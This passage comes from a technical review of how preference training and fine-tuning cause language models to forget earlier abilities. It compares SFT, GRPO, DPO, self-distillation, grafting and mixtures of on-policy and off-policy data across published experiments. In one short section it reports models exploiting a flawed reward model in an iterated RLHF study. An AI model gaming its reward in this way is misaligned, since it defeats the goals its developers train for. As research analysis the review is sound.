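| Qwen-1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25) | 6.2 (48) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen-1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
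| Qwen-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896) | 29.5 (847) | 0.9 (35) |

In three of the six rows, a model forgot more when trained on its own answers than when trained on answers it did not generate. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the training data.

Self-SFT forgot badly, which is surprising given the oracle in the digit experiment. The nearest perfect solution keeps the starting model's proportions among the correct answers, and sampling from the starting model and discarding the mistakes gives exactly that distribution. Self-SFT therefore trains on samples from the ideal distribution. The KL values suggest that it forgot because it did not learn this distribution. On general knowledge, Llama-1B ended up 39 nats from its starting point after Self-SFT, against 4.1 after GRPO. A digit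 has ten possible labels, but a written answer can be worded in a practically endless number of ways, and five samples cover very few of them. Two passes over those samples probably taught the model to repeat them.

Fresh samples avoid this problem for a mathematical reason. If a model trains on its own current answers with no filter at all, the pushes cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

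When a model trains on answers it has just sampled, the updates cancel out on average unless a filter or reward favours some answers over others. With a fixed set of answers, the updates don't cancel, and each pass moves the model further towards those answers.

The model did not need to sample new answers at every step. In a variant called Iterative-SFT, it wrote new answers only at the start of each pass over the prompts. Iterative-SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers and caused little or no forgetting compared with GRPO. This result is promising but not settled, because the test covered only two Qwen models and two tasks. SFT on answers collected during a GRPO run also caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

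DPO pairs generated once go stale in the same way, so the more passes a developer makes over them, the less protection they should expect from the pairs having come from the model. But DPO doesn't imitate the chosen answer outright, and developers often run it for a single pass at a low learning rate, so the losses in the table can't be assumed to apply to it. Generating new pairs a few times during an update would be a precaution that takes little extra work. Lanchantin and colleagues found that occasional refreshes gave DPO nearly the full benefit on the target behaviour, and Iterative-SFT suggests that they may also help with retention.

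The same table weakens the case for KL divergence as a universal predictor of forgetting. The correlation between the two across all entries is 0.52. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama-1B by 71 nats without causing any forgetting, while Self-SFT on general knowledge moved Qwen-1.5B by only 3 nats and caused 14 points of forgetting. Some of this mismatch arises because the tasks' answers differ in length and form. But even within a task, the SFT run with the larger KL forgot less than the other SFT run in four of six cases. The Princeton researchers estimated KL from only 100 examples, so noise may have reversed some of the closer comparisons. The difference between GRPO and the two SFT methods is still clear, since GRPO had by far the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row.

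### DPO on a model's own answers and on another model's

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ran the comparison that bears most directly on preference updates. They wanted to improve two open models, EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B, in several European languages. In every language, each model generated 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model scored them. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and, as the rejected one, an answer that scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average, which is low but not the lowest. They then trained LoRA adapters for one pass with $\beta = 0.1$.

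To test the importance of the source, they repeated the procedure for EuroLLM with answers that aya-3B had written. They also ran SFT on the highest-scoring answers alone. Averaging their results over seven languages gives the change in EuroLLM's benchmark score, in points, after training on all the languages together:

| | EuroLLM's own answers | aya-3B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best answer | 0.0 | −6.8 |
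| DPO on pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The source of the answers made a great difference for SFT but almost none for DPO. Off-policy DPO gained slightly less on average than on-policy DPO but did better in Danish and Italian, and its largest loss in any language was 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require on-policy data, but a difference of 0.2 points is weak support for that conclusion. They also argue that the source of the answers, not their quality, explains the gap. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because aya-3B is the weaker model and they tested the exchange of answers in only one direction.

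The other half of the experiment confirms that a model's own answers offer SFT no guarantee. When aya-3B trained on the best of its own answers, it lost 7.4 points on average. DPO left its average nearly unchanged, with no language moving by more than 0.6 points. (The paper counts gains in 11 of 14 settings for aya-3B, but its table of results shows seven.)

Both DPO and SimPO contrasted good and bad answers from other models, but only SimPO caused forgetting. The two results can both be right because the studies differ in many ways. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for DPO, half the lowest rate that Shenfeld and colleagues tried for SimPO. DPO also used a reference model, unlike SimPO. In CroCo, a single model wrote both answers in a pair, whereas the SimPO pairs contrasted GPT-4o's answers with another model's errors. Such pairs may contain more text that the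 model being trained would hardly ever write itself.

The studies also used different standards of comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much each method had forgotten when it reached a given accuracy on a new task, so SimPO had to learn that task. The CroCo experiments had no such target. Training EuroLLM with DPO on its own answers clearly taught it something, because a judge model preferred the trained model to the original in 54% to 58% of open-ended comparisons, depending on the language. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test for the off-policy version, which may have forgotten little because it learned little.

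The comparison between DPO and SFT has a similar problem. SFT ran at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, 40 times that of DPO, and the study doesn't measure how much either method changed the model. CroCo shows that one pass of DPO at a low learning rate on another model's answers can leave general abilities intact. It doesn't show that DPO is safer than SFT when both change the model by the same amount. It also doesn't show that refusals and other safety behaviour would survive, because its benchmarks cover only language skills, knowledge and reasoning.

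### On-policy self-distillation and its failures

If samples from the current model were enough to prevent forgetting, any method that trains on them should preserve old abilities. On-policy self-distillation tests this. The student model answers a question, and a copy of it that is also given a worked solution or feedback acts as the teacher. At each position in the answer, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. As in online RL, the student learns from text it generated, but it gets a target for every token instead of one reward per answer.

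Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared a method of this kind, called SDPO, with GRPO. Despite its name, SDPO uses no preference pairs. The researchers trained the model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. The model learned much faster with SDPO. After the first stage, it scored 56.4% on competition mathematics with SDPO and 44.7% with GRPO, up from 32.7% before training. By the end of the fourth stage, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and it scored 9.9% on tool use, compared with 48.9% for the starting model. The GRPO model finished above the starting model in every category.

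The teacher was frozen in the runs above. The worst results came from a version that moved the teacher's weights 5% of the way towards the student's at every step. Its scores collapsed to near zero after the third stage. Wang and colleagues blame a feedback loop, in which the student copies a quirk of the teacher, the update carries the quirk back into the teacher, and the next step reinforces it. They tested this on mathematics alone by updating the teacher by the same amount overall, but only once every ten steps. This raised the average score over five benchmarks from 65.3% to 71.8%. Both versions trained on the student's own answers, so the source of the data can't explain the difference.

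Training on a single subject with SDPO did the most harm to benchmarks that were somewhat similar to that subject. Training on mathematics with SDPO lowered the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 62.9% to 58.7%, while GRPO left it at 62.8%. Scores mostly improved on tasks very close to the training subject and on very distant ones. A developer who tests only unrelated abilities could miss this loss.

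Wang and colleagues also found that SDPO changed the model's weights and answers more than GRPO did. That fits the idea that large changes to a model cause forgetting, and it shows that on-policy sampling doesn't always keep the changes small. Training with a target for every token can change a model a lot even when the model wrote the text.

### Retaining abilities with off-policy data

Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, attack the same assumption from the other side. They trained on off-policy data and tried to limit the damage afterwards. The simplest way is to run SFT as usual and then apply only part of the resulting change in weights:

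$$\theta = \theta_{\text{post}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{post}}), \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1,$$

where $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights of the released model and $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$ the weights after SFT. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in weights. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 thus keeps half of the update and cuts the divergence from the released model to about a quarter.

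The full method, called grafting, adds two steps. It learns the update on an earlier checkpoint, such as the model before any instruction training, and then adds the change to the released model. If the new data are very unlike the old, it also deletes the small part of the update that would most alter the model's answers on a sample of old prompts. The method uses an earlier checkpoint because a released model tends to process new material with its existing skills, so training on that material changes the weights behind those skills. In one family of models, updates learned on the base model worked better than those learned after SFT, which in turn worked better than those learned after DPO. Each stage of post-training seems to make a model harder to update cleanly.

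In the clearest comparison, Qwen3-1.7B had to learn 1,125 facts about a fictional world while keeping its ability in competition mathematics. Ordinary SFT taught it the facts but reduced its mathematical ability. Self-distillation preserved that ability almost perfectly but taught it fewer facts. With grafting, the model learned nearly all the facts and its mathematical ability stayed at or above the original level. Each training step was also about ten times faster than in self-distillation, because generating answers took up roughly 90% of the time in self-distillation.

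This shows that off-policy data can teach a model without much forgetting. It is less informative about RL, which Wu and colleagues did not include in the comparison. They tested old abilities only on three mathematics competitions, so the results are little evidence about conversation or safety. The new task was also mathematics in most of the experiments, so a gain on the old tests could come from the new skill. Like Wang and colleagues, they did not train on preference pairs.

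### Source of the data or size of the move

Sampling answers from the current model clearly affects forgetting, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent it. Oracle SFT and grafting preserved old abilities without such sampling, while SDPO lost them despite sampling from the current model throughout training. A better explanation is that fresh samples usually keep a model close to where it started if the training signal only reweights answers the model already gives. GRPO and REINFORCE meet both conditions, but SDPO uses a different kind of signal, and Self-SFT keeps using samples after the model has changed.

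How far the model moves is closer to being the cause of forgetting. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues changed this distance directly by choosing different sets of correct labels, and forgetting changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. For language models the evidence is still mostly correlational, and the failures of KL in *Retaining by Doing* show that a single number is not enough to explain forgetting. The direction of the move must matter too, since a model can change its answers to Countdown puzzles a great deal without changing the weights it needs for other tasks. The success of deleting a small part of an update also suggests that direction matters.

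For SFT and RL on tasks with checkable answers, both the source of the training data and how far the model moves affect forgetting, and the source seems to matter largely because it changes how far the model moves. For DPO, this remains a reasonable hypothesis. CroCo found little forgetting from either source at a low learning rate, and Razin and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers could weaken its refusals, which no rule about sources would have predicted. A proper test, which none of the studies in this section ran, would run DPO on a model's own pairs and on pairs from an equally good outside model, over the same range of learning rates, and compare how well old abilities survive when gains on the new preference are equal.

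## Experiments that mix on-policy and off-policy preference data

A developer can usually draw on more than one source of answers. The company with the carpet-cleaning assistant can sample its own model, and it probably also has public preference datasets, some expert answers and pairs from earlier updates. Mixing these sources might add the new material in off-policy data while keeping changes to the model small, as on-policy data tend to do. Researchers have often found that the several mixtures they tried improve the target behaviour, but there is much less evidence that mixing also protects older abilities.

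### Four ways to mix

Suppose the assistant still recommends dish soap for red wine on wool. Mixing within a pair makes the professional cleaner's vinegar answer the chosen response and the model's own dish-soap answer the rejected one. All the chosen answers then come from one source and all the rejected answers from another, so training on the pairs also teaches the model any consistent difference between the sources, such as length or tone. Yamamoto and Kawahara used pairs of this form, and DPO on them taught the model a style at the expense of facts.

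When on-policy and off-policy data are mixed across pairs, the answers in each pair are either both the model's own or both from other models. For example, one pair might contrast two of the model's own answers about wine, and another might contrast two answers about candle wax that other models wrote. Knowing whether the model wrote an answer therefore doesn't help predict which answer in a pair is better.

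Mixing across stages means training on the sources one after the other. For example, the company could run DPO on a public dataset of other models' answers, sample new pairs from the resulting model, and run DPO again on those.

Mixing across rounds means training on old pairs along with new ones. When the company trains version 8, it adds the pairs it collected from version 6 to the new ones from version 7. The version 6 answers were on-policy when they were collected but are now near-policy at best. Meta reused samples from earlier rounds when it trained Llama 2. Old pairs also train the model again on behaviour it learned in earlier updates, so this kind of mixing overlaps with replay. The other kinds, which mix data within pairs, across pairs or across stages, may include no data about earlier behaviour.

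### Equal numbers of on-policy and off-policy pairs

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested the simplest mixture across pairs. They took half the pairs from an existing dataset and half from the model they were about to train, then ran ordinary DPO. They started from either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training from Meta, or Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which was built on the same base model but had only had SFT.

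The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose answers come from 17 models, or from HelpSteer2, whose answers come from a few models and human annotators. For the on-policy pairs, the starting model answered each prompt several times, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. Every method made one pass over the same number of pairs with $\beta = 0.1$, so the mixture did not benefit from extra data.

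Li and Khashabi compared the mixture, which they call SimpleMix, with DPO on either source alone and with two more elaborate methods. HyPO adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to off-policy DPO. DPO-Mix-P, a method by Shi and colleagues, samples answers from two blends of the current model and the starting model:

$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2},$$

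each rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and training has raised the probability of one of them from 10% to 40%. The left-hand blend exaggerates the change and gives that answer 62% of the time. The right-hand blend falls between the two models, at 21%. DPO-Mix-P therefore varies how the model samples but brings in no outside answers.

The main measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, a version that compares answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for the judge's liking for long answers. The table gives the win rates in per cent:

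| | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Off-policy DPO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| On-policy DPO | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| HyPO | 18.1 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.3 | 17.8 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| SimpleMix | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

SimpleMix came first in all four settings, although neither source did much better than the other on its own. The paper's headline average gains, 6.03 points over the single sources and 3.05 points over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P, match the results for Tulu alone. For Llama, which is closer to a deployed assistant, the gains are 3.0 and 1.8 points. With 805 prompts, chance can easily shift a win rate by a point or two, so the smaller differences for Llama are suggestive at best. Li and Khashabi also used one learning rate and one $\beta$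 throughout, which may not have suited every method equally.

They then divided the AlpacaEval prompts by subject. On questions with checkable answers, on-policy DPO improved Llama more than off-policy DPO did, by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in programming. Off-policy DPO was ahead by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. Answer length did not explain the pattern. A plausible reason is that a model can often reach a correct solution by itself and only needs to do so more reliably, whereas its stories benefit from ideas the model would not have had. But the 805 prompts fall into 16 categories, with about 50 in each on average, so the differences could be due to chance, especially those on open-ended tasks.

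With the total number of pairs held constant, an even split between on-policy and off-policy data gave the highest AlpacaEval score for both models on UltraFeedback. Li and Khashabi found no clear pattern in how much the results varied at different ratios. They also note that an even split had worked well in earlier research on reinforcement learning outside language models. This evidence reasonably supports starting with an even split, but not treating it as a rule, since both models have 8 billion parameters and the test used one dataset.

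Outside answers may help because they add variety. Li and Khashabi tested whether more varied answers from Llama would work as well, either by sampling more randomly or by instructing it to answer differently from before. More random sampling gave win rates between 26.2% and 26.9%, and the instruction gave 21.4%, all below SimpleMix's 29.4%. The reward model also gave these more varied answers low scores, so variety seems to help only when the answers are good. Consistent with this, the win rate rose further when they kept only the best 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs and mixed them with an equal number of on-policy pairs.

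### Off-policy data first, then on-policy data

The starting model makes a larger difference in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, which tested mixing across stages. The researchers trained three models in two rounds of DPO and tried every order of the two sources. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. The on-policy pairs came from the model as it stood at the start of the round, and a small preference model called PairRM labelled both kinds. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, again corrected for length:

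| Data in each round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

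"No preference training" here means none in this experiment, since Meta had already given Llama some. In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr, which had only had SFT, gained less than half as much from on-policy data as from off-policy data. But once Zephyr had trained on off-policy pairs, its own answers became the better source and raised its win rate by another 12.5 points. Phi-2, the smallest of the three at 2.7 billion parameters, barely changed with either source and got slightly worse when trained on its own answers.

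The researchers explain this by dividing preference training into two stages, which they call preference injection and preference fine-tuning. In the first stage, the model is still poor at producing answers people like, so it learns little from rankings of its own answers and needs a diverse set of outside ones. In the second, the model produces good answers fairly often and gains more from high-quality pairs, which it can now generate itself.

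One experiment separated the answers' quality and diversity from their source by training Zephyr on pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written. These answers were off-policy for Zephyr, but better and less diverse than UltraFeedback's. When training started from the SFT model, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, while UltraFeedback raised it by 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, while a second round on UltraFeedback added only 3.0.

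This fits the two-stage account, but the comparison is flawed because a second round on UltraFeedback reuses pairs the model has already trained on, whereas the Llama pairs are new to it. When Zephyr's first round was on-policy, UltraFeedback still added 8.5 points in the second round. Some of the apparent change in which data helps the model may therefore come from reusing data. The researchers also measure diversity by how much the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair differ, which is closer to contrast than to variety.

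Their test for a model's stage is simple:

1. Take about 2,000 prompts for which off-policy pairs exist.
2. Have the current model write two answers to each prompt.
3. Compare each of its answers with each of the two off-policy answers, using the preference model as the judge.
4. Count the wins. If the off-policy answers win more often, the model is in the injection stage and should train on them. Otherwise it should train on its own answers.

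For example, if the model's answers win 5,000 of the 8,000 comparisons, its score is 0.625 and it should train on-policy. The paper defines the score as the share of wins that go to off-policy answers, but its algorithm and results make sense only if the score is the model's own share. Llama scored 0.62 at the start, Zephyr 0.40 and Phi-2 0.23. After a round of training on off-policy data, Zephyr scored 0.66.

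The researchers later added Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, bringing the total to 15 decisions about which data source to use next. The score was right about the more effective source in 14 of them, although several differences were under a point. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round, when a score of 0.58 indicated on-policy data but UltraFeedback improved the model more. The test took about 3% of the computation of one training pass, so a developer could feasibly run it before every update.

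A deployed assistant has usually had a lot of preference training, so Llama is the nearest match. Llama did worse when it started with off-policy data, ending at 40.6% after an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one, compared with 44.5% after two on-policy rounds. But the result also depends on the dataset. Most of UltraFeedback's answers come from models that Llama-3 had already overtaken. If the company obtained answers from much better experts, the same assistant could be back in the injection stage for those prompts. The decision also depends on the preference model, and the researchers acknowledge that a biased one would lead to a choice that reflects its biases.

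The order can also hurt performance. The researchers repeated the experiment with SLiC-HF, another method that trains directly on preference pairs. Off-policy training took Llama to 28.9% on AlpacaEval, and the on-policy round that followed lowered it to 12.7%. DPO did not collapse with the same sequence. These comparisons used only AlpacaEval, so they measure how well each order taught the target but not what the models forgot.

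### Another model's chosen answer and the model's own rejected one

In its first round, Zephyr gained less from the higher-quality Llama pairs than from UltraFeedback, which is evidence against the view that better answers are always better data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. They also give a theory of what happens when the chosen and rejected answers in a pair come from different sources.

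Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the distribution that supplies the chosen answers and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the one that supplies the rejected answers, and suppose each side is drawn independently. Then the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, everything cancels except $\pi_w$, so the best solution is to copy the source of the chosen answers. At the smaller values of $\beta$ that developers use, the best solution exaggerates the differences between that source and the reference model. Suppose the reference model opens half of its answers with a greeting and the outside source does so 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model would greet users 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio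 is raised to the tenth power and the figure becomes 98%. Mixing sources within a pair carries this risk even if no annotator cares about greetings. Actual training stops well short of the best solution but moves toward it.

Pan and colleagues also analyse an online version in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model keeps supplying new rejected ones. Near the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

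$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big]}_{\text{SFT loss}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big).$$

When the rejected answers are the model's own current samples, equal downward pushes on them cancel on average, which leaves mainly the upward push on the chosen answers, as in SFT. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty has a weight of only 0.05. Using the model's own rejected answers is therefore unlikely to keep forgetting low when the chosen answers come from another model, because SFT on another model's answers was among the methods that caused the most forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*.

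The experiment supports the approximation. Starting from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the researchers used a reward model to sort existing answers to each prompt into five grades, from best to worst. They then trained on the best answers in different ways. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and all figures are percentages averaged over three runs:

| Dataset and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU | IFEval |
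|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 |
| Open Assistant 2: SFT on the best answers | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 |
| Open Assistant 2: DPO, model's own answers rejected | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 |
| Open Assistant 2: DPO, existing answers rejected | 19.2–20.9 | 62.6–62.8 | 71.4–72.7 |
| UltraFeedback: SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 |
| UltraFeedback: DPO, model's own answers rejected | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
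| UltraFeedback: DPO, existing answers rejected | 33.6–36.5 | 62.5–64.8 | 76.0–77.4 |

The ranges cover four grades of rejected answer. The SFT and mixed-pair rows are nearly the same on both datasets, as the theory predicts. The table also allows a comparison about forgetting that Pan and colleagues do not make. With the same chosen answers, the model kept more of its general knowledge when the rejected answers came from existing datasets than when it generated them itself. On Open Assistant 2, training on the mixed pairs lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points, while training on the existing pairs did not lower it. The difference is small, and the two kinds of run may have differed in other settings, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if on-policy answers protected a model whether they were chosen or rejected.

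The results on UltraFeedback are fairly convincing evidence that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than that of the rejected ones. With the worst answers as the rejected ones, improving the chosen answers from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best answers as the chosen ones, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when the rejected answers changed. In a further test, changing only the rejected answers nearly doubled or more than doubled the average reward gap, but added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Better chosen answers at a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

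The findings on Zephyr may conflict because the Llama pairs contrast two samples from the same model, which might be too alike for a less trained model to learn much from. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has little to learn from when the chosen and rejected distributions almost coincide. If so, quality would matter most once the pairs have enough contrast, but no experiment has tested this explanation on Zephyr.

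They also varied the on-policy share over a narrow range. By their description, they kept the chosen answers and replaced the rejected ones with the model's own for 10% or 20% of prompts. With good chosen answers, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% at a 10% share and 39.2% at 20%. With poor chosen answers, it rose from 25.8% to 27.7% at 10% and 27.4% at 20%. On-policy answers thus seem to help more when the chosen answers are already good.

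Pan and colleagues chose these low shares because they think relying heavily on on-policy data is likely to make training unstable and sharply reduce performance. They cite two earlier papers for this but did not observe it themselves. Li and Khashabi's results give little support to a limit as low as 20%, since an even split did best and training wholly on-policy caused no collapse. Llama-3 also did best after two rounds of training only on its own answers. The SLiC-HF collapse shows that on-policy training can fail badly, but it happened with a different loss and after a round of training on off-policy data.

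Pan and colleagues were not studying forgetting, but unlike most of this literature, they report enough general benchmarks to reveal some losses. The largest was on IFEval, where the score fell from 74.3% to 66.5% after DPO on Open Assistant 2 with low-grade chosen answers and the worst rejected ones. The score fell by 1.6 to 4.1 points in the other six Open Assistant 2 runs and rose in all seven corresponding UltraFeedback runs, so the dataset mattered more here than who wrote the rejected answers.

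Such losses are possible despite one of their theorems, which states that a DPO step leaves an answer's probability unchanged if that answer can't occur in the preference data. The proof treats each answer as separately adjustable and so ignores the weights that answers share. Their own IFEval scores show that real models don't follow the theorem.

### Pairs from earlier rounds

Mixing data across rounds is closest to what a company with a deployed assistant would do. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used PPO, an online RL algorithm, rather than DPO. In each round, they trained a reward model on preference pairs and then trained the language model to score well on it.

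The language model was Pythia-410M, which is tiny by current standards, and most of the reward models had 70 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than human annotators, labelled the pairs. The researchers call its scores the gold reward and treat them as what people want. Comparing the gold reward with the smaller reward model's scores makes overoptimisation easy to see.

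Each round began with the latest model answering 1,000 instructions twice. The researchers compared reward models trained on the latest round's pairs alone, on the pairs from all rounds, and on a sample from all rounds no larger than a single round. To isolate the effect of the training data, they restarted the language model from its SFT version every time.

Pooling gave the highest gold reward in both the second and fourth rounds. Its lead was clearest when the language model was 50 to 200 nats from the SFT model. The other two methods also did far better than a single round. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but in the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance with every method. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

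The results for the fixed-size sample suggest that the pooled set did well because of its size, rather than because old pairs preserve what the model learned earlier. The fixed-size sample also contained old pairs, yet it did only slightly better than the latest round alone. By the fourth round, the pooled set held four times as many pairs, and the researchers link its success to earlier evidence that reward models trained on more data are harder to exploit. The simulated annotator's preferences also stayed the same throughout. With real users whose tastes shift, training on the oldest pairs could reinforce preferences that people no longer have.

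The starting point of each round mattered even more. The researchers compared restarting from the SFT model, continuing from the latest model, and starting from a weighted average of the latest model's weights and the weights that model had started from. Restarting was the most reliable. Models that continued from the latest version overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold reward was no higher than zero in rounds three and four. A control group that used the same sampled data but restarted each time kept improving. Models that started from averaged weights improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarting within four rounds, and the worst runs did not recover.

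The distance from the SFT model accumulates when each round continues from the last. Long optimisation also makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves online RL with few distinct answers to compare. These are reasons for a company to retrain an earlier general model on all the preference data instead of continuing from the last release. Retraining repeats work, however, and the researchers note that restarting also limits how far the model can improve.

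It is risky to assume that the result holds for DPO. Here the old pairs trained only the reward model, and the language model always learned from its own current samples. In DPO, the old pairs would train the language model directly. If a pair contained a rejected answer from version 6 that version 8 would hardly ever give, DPO would still lower that answer's probability, with the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe. A reward model can learn from the same pair without causing this effect.

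Wolf and colleagues measured the gold reward and the KL divergence but did not test earlier abilities. Their continued models regressed on the target because they exploited a flawed reward, a problem that would need a different remedy from forgetting.

### Whether mixing protects old abilities

None of these four studies set out to measure forgetting. The strongest hint that mixing prevents it is in the appendix to the SimpleMix paper, which lists the scores on eight general benchmarks separately. Li and Khashabi don't discuss it. When they trained Tulu on UltraFeedback, its MMLU score changed as follows:

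| Training | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.7 |
| Off-policy DPO | 58.8 |
| On-policy DPO | 58.7 |
| HyPO | 62.2 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 64.2 |
| SimpleMix | 63.6 |

DPO on either on-policy or off-policy data alone lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about five points, while an even mixture of the two left it almost unchanged. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is too large to be explained by chance variation in the choice of questions. The main results report an average over all eight benchmarks, which barely reflects the drop. For on-policy DPO, that average was 59.7 both before and after training because the other seven scores rose by an average of 0.7 points, offsetting the drop in MMLU.

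This result is weak evidence, since the loss occurred in only one of the four settings. On HelpSteer2, Tulu's MMLU score hardly moved under any method, and Llama's rose slightly on both datasets. It would also be strange for two harmful sources to become harmless when combined, unless they do different kinds of damage that cancel out, or the damage begins only after many pairs from the same source. Variation between training runs is a simpler explanation, and the paper reports no repeated runs for this table.

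Pan and colleagues trained the same Tulu model on UltraFeedback prompts, so their experiments provide a partial check. In their seven offline runs, MMLU ended between 61.4 and 64.8, compared with 62.1 at the start, and no run came close to losing five points. Replacing 10% or 20% of the rejected answers with the model's own answers changed MMLU by at most 0.2 points. When the chosen answers were good, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was 58.6% without on-policy answers and 56.7% and 56.4% with them. Both lower scores were still well above the starting model's 46.8%, so the on-policy answers reduced a gain from training but did not erase an old ability.

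Scores also depend heavily on how a test is run. On IFEval, the same Tulu checkpoint scored 31.8% in Li and Khashabi's evaluation and 74.3% in Pan and colleagues'. Comparisons within a study may still be sound, but a developer can't attribute a difference between scores from separate papers to forgetting.

Even reliable results on these benchmarks would cover only part of what a deployed assistant can lose, because most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. None of the four studies checked whether a mixture preserved refusals or preferences from an earlier update, counted negative flips, or compared mixtures at an equal gain on the target. SimpleMix can't have kept its MMLU score just by learning less, though, because it also had the highest win rate.

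The evidence does not yet show that mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs protects old abilities. An even mixture is a sensible way to improve a model on a new preference, particularly when the off-policy answers are good, and in these experiments it did no visible harm to general knowledge. But such a mixture may contain no prompts about poisons or requested formats, so a developer who wants to preserve the model's behaviour on those prompts has to add data or constraints that cover them.

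## Tests of methods designed to retain earlier alignment

Several research groups have built methods that supply such data or constraints. The methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed while the model learns, which may be its earlier preferences, a store of old examples or part of the old weights. Another approach changes the earlier training so that later updates do less damage.

### Holding earlier preferences in place

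Replaying old preference pairs with DPO has an awkward side effect. The loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin grows, so every replay pushes apart two answers that the model may already separate well enough. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, replace this open-ended push with a fixed target. For each prompt they take the set $Y$ of answers in the dataset and look only at the model's relative probabilities for them, which they call the sampling distribution:

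$$P_\theta(y \mid Y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in Y} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}.$$

The target for update $t$ is the exact solution of preference training, restricted to the same answers:

$$P^*_t(y \mid Y) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

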